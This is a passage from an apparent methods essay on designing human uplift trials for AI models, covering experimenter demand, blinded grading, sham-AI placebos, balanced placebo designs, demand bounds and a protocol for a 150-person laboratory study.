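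Paying for results in both arms gives participants a reason to work that doesn't depend on the researchers' hopes, so it can shrink both e1 and e0. Even a modest payment may outweigh the wish to please. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) estimated that, in a simple online effort task, pleasing the researcher was worth as much to participants as a 20 percent rise in the money at stake.

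The same bonus can still motivate the arms differently, because controls can expect to earn less per hour of work when they are unlikely to succeed without AI. One solution is to pay smaller amounts for each step that blinded staff can verify. Another is to reward the top quarter of participants in each arm, so that controls compete only with each other, although competition may stop participants from sharing ideas. Any bonus also gives controls a reason to use AI secretly. Practitioners therefore suggested an amnesty after the trial, in which participants can admit to breaking the rules without losing money.

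### Graders who recognize AI prose

Blinding the graders doesn't change e1 or e0. It removes a separate error, which can be written as g:

D = T + e1 − e0 + g

In medical trials with subjective scales, grading bias averaged about a quarter of a standard deviation when observers knew who had received the treatment. To prevent this bias, *Principles and Guidelines* recommends removing identifying data, shuffling the work from both arms, and using graders who have no other role in the study. It also suggests setting a minimum for agreement between graders, such as 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The main drawback of these steps is the staff time they take.

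These steps are enough for a tube of cells, but a written plan can reveal its arm through its style. Chatbots tend to produce fluent, evenly organized text with many headings, and participants often paste it in. Suppose a grader adds k points to any plan that she thinks came from the AI arm, and guesses the arm correctly with probability q. The AI arm gains kq points on average and the control arm gains k(1 − q), so

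g = k(2q − 1)

If k is 4 and she guesses correctly 80 percent of the time, g is 2.4 points. If she can only guess at random, g is zero even though she still favors AI.

A fixed answer form with short fields for materials, quantities and the order of steps would remove much of the writing style from participants' plans. Researchers could also have one language model rewrite every plan from both arms in the same plain prose. But the model may repair confused plans as it rewrites them, which would help whichever arm wrote worse plans, so an expert should compare some rewrites with the originals.

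Graders should record which arm they think each plan came from. Unbiased graders may still guess better than chance, because if AI helps, a good plan is more likely to come from the AI arm. Researchers can test for bias directly by writing the same plan in two styles, one of them chatbot-like, and giving each version to different graders. If the chatbot-like version scores higher, style is affecting the grades.

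### Whether a language model can have a placebo

A placebo has to be convincing and have no effect of its own. Sham AI has met both conditions in short experiments where the AI supposedly adjusted puzzles or a cursor in the background. But a sham chatbot has to answer questions. Participants will notice empty answers, and convincing but wrong answers will harm their performance. If such a chatbot lowered scores by 6 points and a real tool raised them by 10, the measured uplift in a trial comparing them would be 16 points.

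Sham AI also requires deception, which experimental economists effectively ban. Collins gives two of their reasons. People who suspect a trick behave differently, as some participants did in Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, and people who learn that researchers lied to them may distrust the next study. This distrust is a bigger problem on recruitment sites, where the same people take part in many experiments. Researchers also rarely check whether participants believed a fake AI was real or treated it like a real one.

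*Principles and Guidelines* allows deception if an ethics board approves it and participants learn the truth afterwards. Deception may be acceptable in a ten-minute puzzle study, but giving novices false laboratory instructions for eight weeks is hard to justify.

Technically true descriptions can still mislead. In experiments that Collins discusses, Logg and colleagues described an average of other people's estimates as the output of an algorithm, so that they could present the same advice as either human or automated without lying. Collins objects that "algorithm" suggests something more sophisticated than an average. Calling an ordinary search box "AI-powered" would mislead in the same way.

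Blinding requires concealment, but not necessarily lies. Patients in a drug trial agree to take a pill without knowing whether it is the drug. Participants in an uplift trial could similarly agree to use one of several AI models, some much weaker than others, without knowing which. If everyone uses the same interface and expects the same help, the difference between the arms is

D = (Tnew − Told) + (enew − eold)

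where the second bracket should be close to zero. If a new model adds 10 points, an old one adds 6, and belief adds 3 to both, the arms average 63 and 59. The difference of 4 points is the new model's real advantage.

Comparing a new model with models that are already public cannot measure the total effect of having AI. But for a company deciding whether to release the new model, its advantage over public models may be the better quantity to estimate. The drawback is that a smaller difference is harder to detect. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a 10-point difference with 80 percent probability takes about 63 people in each arm, while a 4-point difference takes about 392.

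Participants may also work out which model they have by asking it, or from its speed, refusals, or knowledge of recent events. Researchers would have to equalize response times and stop both models from naming themselves. They would also need model versions that don't change. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model began refusing more requests during the design of a study, and that the earlier version was no longer available.

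Participants should guess which model they are using after the first session and again at the end. Correct guesses after the first session suggest that something has revealed the model, but correct guesses at the end may only mean that the better model helped more.

An active control, such as a library of protocols or an hour a week with an expert, narrows the gap between e1 and e0 if controls expect it to help about as much as the AI arm expects the chatbot to. However, the trial then measures the AI's benefit relative to that control. If the library raises scores by 4 points and the AI raises them by 10, the difference between arms is 6 points.

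*Principles and Guidelines* recommends giving controls a placeholder interface with the same layout as the AI arm's but the AI features disabled. This prevents the effect of a better layout from being mistaken for an effect of the AI. It might also increase resentment, because a chat box that doesn't work reminds controls of what they lack.

No placebo exists for comparing people who have a chatbot with people who don't, as Zhang and colleagues pointed out, but researchers can blind a comparison between two chatbots. A trial with three arms (no AI, an old model and a new one) would provide both comparisons, and any advantage of the new model over the old could not come simply from participants' belief that they had AI.

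### Recording what participants believe

Researchers have to measure expectations before and after participants learn their arm to find out whether assignment changes them. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends recording attitudes to AI, confidence and motivation before random assignment. More specifically, researchers could ask all participants to predict their scores both with and without AI, then to repeat the prediction for their own arm once they know it. Suppose controls predict 48 points without AI before assignment, and 43 after learning they won't have it. The task hasn't changed, so the 5-point drop suggests that assignment discouraged them.

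Measuring expectations takes a few minutes and gives a useful warning about e0. It doesn't measure e0 itself, because expectations can fall by 5 points while scores stay the same. In the sham-AI experiments, expectations changed far more than performance did.

Asking about AI beforehand can also change how people behave. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (2023) compares asking before the treatment, asking afterwards, and randomly choosing when to ask. Asking before may prime participants, and the treatment may change their answers if they are asked afterwards. In one of the paper's examples, a standard analysis suggested that the treatment's effect depended on the characteristic being measured, but randomization alone didn't support that conclusion. The researchers needed several further assumptions to get a similar result. An uplift trial could ask a random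 half of participants for predictions beforehand and check whether their scores differ from the other half's, although a small trial would detect only a large difference.

Researchers should ask participants what they think the hypothesis is after the main task, as Woodley and colleagues did, so that the question can't affect the result. They should ask an open question before showing any list of possible answers, so that the list can't suggest one.

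The Perceived Awareness of the Research Hypothesis scale measures how aware participants think they are of what a study is testing. *Thought probes during prospective memory encoding* (Scullin, McDaniel and colleagues, 2018) used the scale with 59 people in one of eight experiments on how people store an intention, such as remembering to press a key when they see the name of a fruit. Few participants guessed the hypotheses correctly, which helped the researchers argue that demand characteristics did not explain their results.

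The scale would be less informative in an uplift trial, where almost everyone would report high awareness. It also measures perceived awareness, so a participant who is confidently wrong could score as high as one who is right. Researchers should therefore also ask participants which result they think the team wants, and whether that belief changed how they worked. Even honest answers to the second question may be wrong, because people don't always notice why they tried harder.

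Excluding everyone who guessed the hypothesis correctly can bias a result that had no demand effect to begin with. Suppose each arm has 100 people. In the AI arm, 50 score 70 and 50 score 50, while in the control arm, 50 score 60 and 50 score 40. The averages are 60 and 50, and the true effect is 10 points.

Now suppose that people who visibly benefited from the AI are more likely to decide that the study is about its benefits. In the AI arm, 30 high scorers and 10 low scorers guess correctly. In the control arm, 20 high scorers and 20 low scorers do. Excluding the correct guessers leaves the AI arm with 20 people who scored 70 and 40 who scored 50, an average of 56.7. The control average is still 50. The exclusions have reduced the measured effect to 6.7 points, even though guessing didn't change anyone's behavior.

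*A fragile effect* raises the same concern about a different exclusion rule, which left out people whose choices between money now and money later were erratic. The researchers noted that exclusions alone can produce a significant result, so they repeated any significant analysis with everyone included. Uplift researchers should likewise treat the result for all participants as the main one. Excluding people based on guesses made before assignment would not create this bias, because the AI could not have influenced those guesses. But in an uplift trial, it might leave only the few people who hadn't been paying attention.

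### Told AI or not, given AI or not

The balanced placebo design varies what researchers tell participants separately from what they give them. Alcohol researchers have used it to separate the effects of drinking from the effects of believing that one has drunk. Applied to AI, it produces four groups, shown here with invented average scores:

| | Given AI | Given no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Told they have AI | 63 | 53 |
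| Told they have no AI | 56 | 46 |

An ordinary trial has only the groups that scored 63 and 46, so it reports an uplift of 17 points. Adding the other two groups lets us separate the effect of the tool from the effect of belief. Participants in the same row hold the same belief and differ only in whether they have AI, so the tool's effect T is 10 points (63 − 53 or 56 − 46). Participants in the same column have the same tool and differ only in belief, so e1 − e0 is 7 points (63 − 56 or 53 − 46).

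The design can also detect an interaction, which the equation for D leaves out. If people who know they have AI trust it too much, the group that scored 63 might score only 58. The tool would then add 5 points for people who know they have it and 10 for people who don't. According to *Principles and Guidelines*, detecting such a difference takes about four times as many participants as detecting the tool's average effect. With a standard deviation of 20 points, a 10-point interaction would require about 504 people, compared with 126 for a 10-point average effect.

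Creating the groups is harder than analyzing them. Participants who are told they have AI but get none need a sham tool, which could work for a short task. The hardest group to create is the one that gets AI but believes it has none. A chatbot helps only people who read its answers, so these participants would have to think the answers came from somewhere else. Hiding the AI is easier with a background tool, such as search software that uses AI to rank results without telling users.

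Researchers could disguise a chatbot as a human expert. Yin and colleagues, in a study that Collins cites, told participants that responses came from a person or an AI, regardless of the real source. But a participant who thinks an expert is answering still believes she is getting help, and may trust the answers more than if she thought they came from a chatbot.

A feasible alternative is to give everyone help and vary both its real source and its stated source between AI and a human expert. Comparing the four groups would show how much the AI label matters, but not how people react to having no help. Researchers would still have to lie to half the participants. They would also need experts who can answer every question, and AI replies slow enough to pass for a person typing.

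### Bounding the demand effect

De Quidt and colleagues deliberately push demand in both directions, rather than trying to remove it, and use the results as limits. In an uplift trial, researchers would randomly divide each arm in two. One half would read that the researchers expect people who see these instructions to score higher than they normally would, and the other half would read the same statement with "lower" in place of "higher". This wording makes both statements true, because the researchers do expect each one to move scores in the direction it describes.

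Let A be the average the AI arm would reach if nobody cared what the researchers wanted, and C the same for the control arm. Let A+ and C+ be the averages under the positive cue, and A− and C− the averages under the negative one. If the cues push scores past their natural level in each direction, then

A− ≤ A ≤ A+ and C− ≤ C ≤ C+

The difference A − C is smallest when A is as low as possible and C as high as possible, and largest when the reverse is true. So

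A− − C+ ≤ A − C ≤ A+ − C−

Suppose the results are as follows:

| | Positive cue | Negative cue |
|---|---|---|
| AI arm | 64 | 58 |
| Control arm | 52 | 47 |

The effect without demand then lies between 58 − 52 = 6 and 64 − 47 = 17 points. This range excludes zero, so participants' wish to please can't explain the whole uplift. But it includes the hypothetical company's 8-point threshold, so the company can't use it to decide whether to restrict the model.

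Comparing people who read the same cue gives estimates that are much closer together, 12 points under the positive cue (64 − 52) and 11 under the negative one (58 − 47). These estimates are correct only if each cue leaves the same amount of demand in both arms. When de Quidt and colleagues tested whether performance pay increases effort, all their estimates of this kind were within 10 percent of the ordinary estimate. Their bounds from weak cues were also narrow, with a width of about 11 percent of the effect.

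One of the method's two main assumptions is monotonicity, which means that a cue to score higher doesn't lower the average and a cue to score lower doesn't raise it. This held well in simple games. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth's *Online Appendix* reports that when people played a dictator game with and without a positive cue, 180 of 266 moved in the requested direction and 7 moved against it. In a game about risk, the numbers were 146 and 16 out of 247. Programmers who feel strongly about AI may be more defiant, as regular players of violent games were.

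The other assumption, Bounding, is that the cues push scores at least to their natural level on each side. Each cue must therefore outweigh whatever participants already believe about the researchers' wishes. In de Quidt and colleagues' model, that belief runs from −1 (the researchers certainly want low scores) to 1 (they certainly want high ones). Suppose a control participant has seen a web address containing "ai-speedup" and puts her belief at −0.8. A positive cue with a strength of 0.5 changes it to

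(0.5 − 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = −0.5

The control participant still thinks the researchers want her to do badly, so C+ may be lower than C. If the control arm's natural average were 54 instead of at most 52, the true effect could be 58 − 54 = 4 points, which is outside the supposed range. Uplift trials give strong hints about the hypothesis, so the weak cues that work in economic games may not be enough. Stronger cues, which ask for a favor, are safer but produce wider bounds.

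Even when both assumptions hold, the bounds cover only the wish to please, not any effects of resentment, rivalry or trust in the tool. A cue could also change how much the AI arm trusts the chatbot, in which case the bounds would no longer isolate demand. Participants who are used to being deceived in experiments may ignore the cues, which would make the bounds invalid.

Dividing participants into more groups makes the estimates less precise. With 150 participants and a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95 percent interval around the estimate from an ordinary two-arm trial extends 6.4 points in each direction. If researchers divide the same people into four groups, the interval around each bound extends about 9 points in each direction, from −3 to 15 for the lower bound of 6 and from 8 to 26 for the upper bound of 17. Getting back to 6.4 points takes 300 participants. Adding a group without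 a cue to each arm, which would let researchers check Monotonicity, raises the total to 450.

### A package for 150 people

A laboratory trial with 150 participants is too small for a balanced placebo design or useful demand bounds. With 75 people in each arm, it has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 9 points at the usual 5 percent significance level. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a 0.5 percent level for new claims about AI, which raises the detectable difference to about 12 points. It also suggests planning for effects of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, which would take roughly 330 to 590 participants at that level. Researchers with 150 participants should keep two arms and choose safeguards that don't divide the participants further.

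| Stage | What the researchers do | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Test a neutral notice and consent form on about 50 outsiders | Demand in both arms |
| Before assignment | Give everyone a practice task and record predicted scores with and without AI | A baseline for effort and expectations |
| Assignment | Randomize within levels of skill and promise controls later access to a safe model | Balanced arms, less resentment |
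| Eight weeks of work | Separate the arms, rotate staff, pay for verified steps and log active time | Rivalry, giving up, covert help |
| After the first week | Repeat the prediction for the participant's own arm | Signs of discouragement or overconfidence |
| Grading | Blind the graders, use a fixed answer form and record their guesses about each arm | Grader bias |
| End | Ask about the hypothesis, offer an amnesty for AI use and interview anyone who left | Evidence on e1, e0 and cheating |

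Most of this takes staff time, and the main additional expenses are the bonuses and the second workspace. If money is short, the predictions made before assignment should be cut last, because researchers can't collect them later.

Researchers can test the demand cues in a separate online experiment, using a two-hour task from the same field. With 784 people in four groups of 196, the interval around each bound would extend about 4 points in each direction. Paying participants $15 an hour, as Woodley and colleagues did, would cost about $23,500. They would work 1,568 hours in total, compared with 23,400 hours for 150 people on Hong and colleagues' schedule. The results would suggest a plausible size for demand effects in the laboratory, but researchers could not use them to correct the laboratory result because the online task is so short.

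The protocol should state how large a reaction would change the decision. If the trial measures an uplift of 12 points and the threshold is 8, the tool's effect is below the threshold only if e1 − e0 is more than 4 points. If the researchers think any value from −4 to 4 is plausible, they should report the tool's effect as 8 to 16 points before allowing for chance, and about 2 to 22 after. With 150 participants, that range will often include the threshold, so the company should decide before the trial what it will do in that case.
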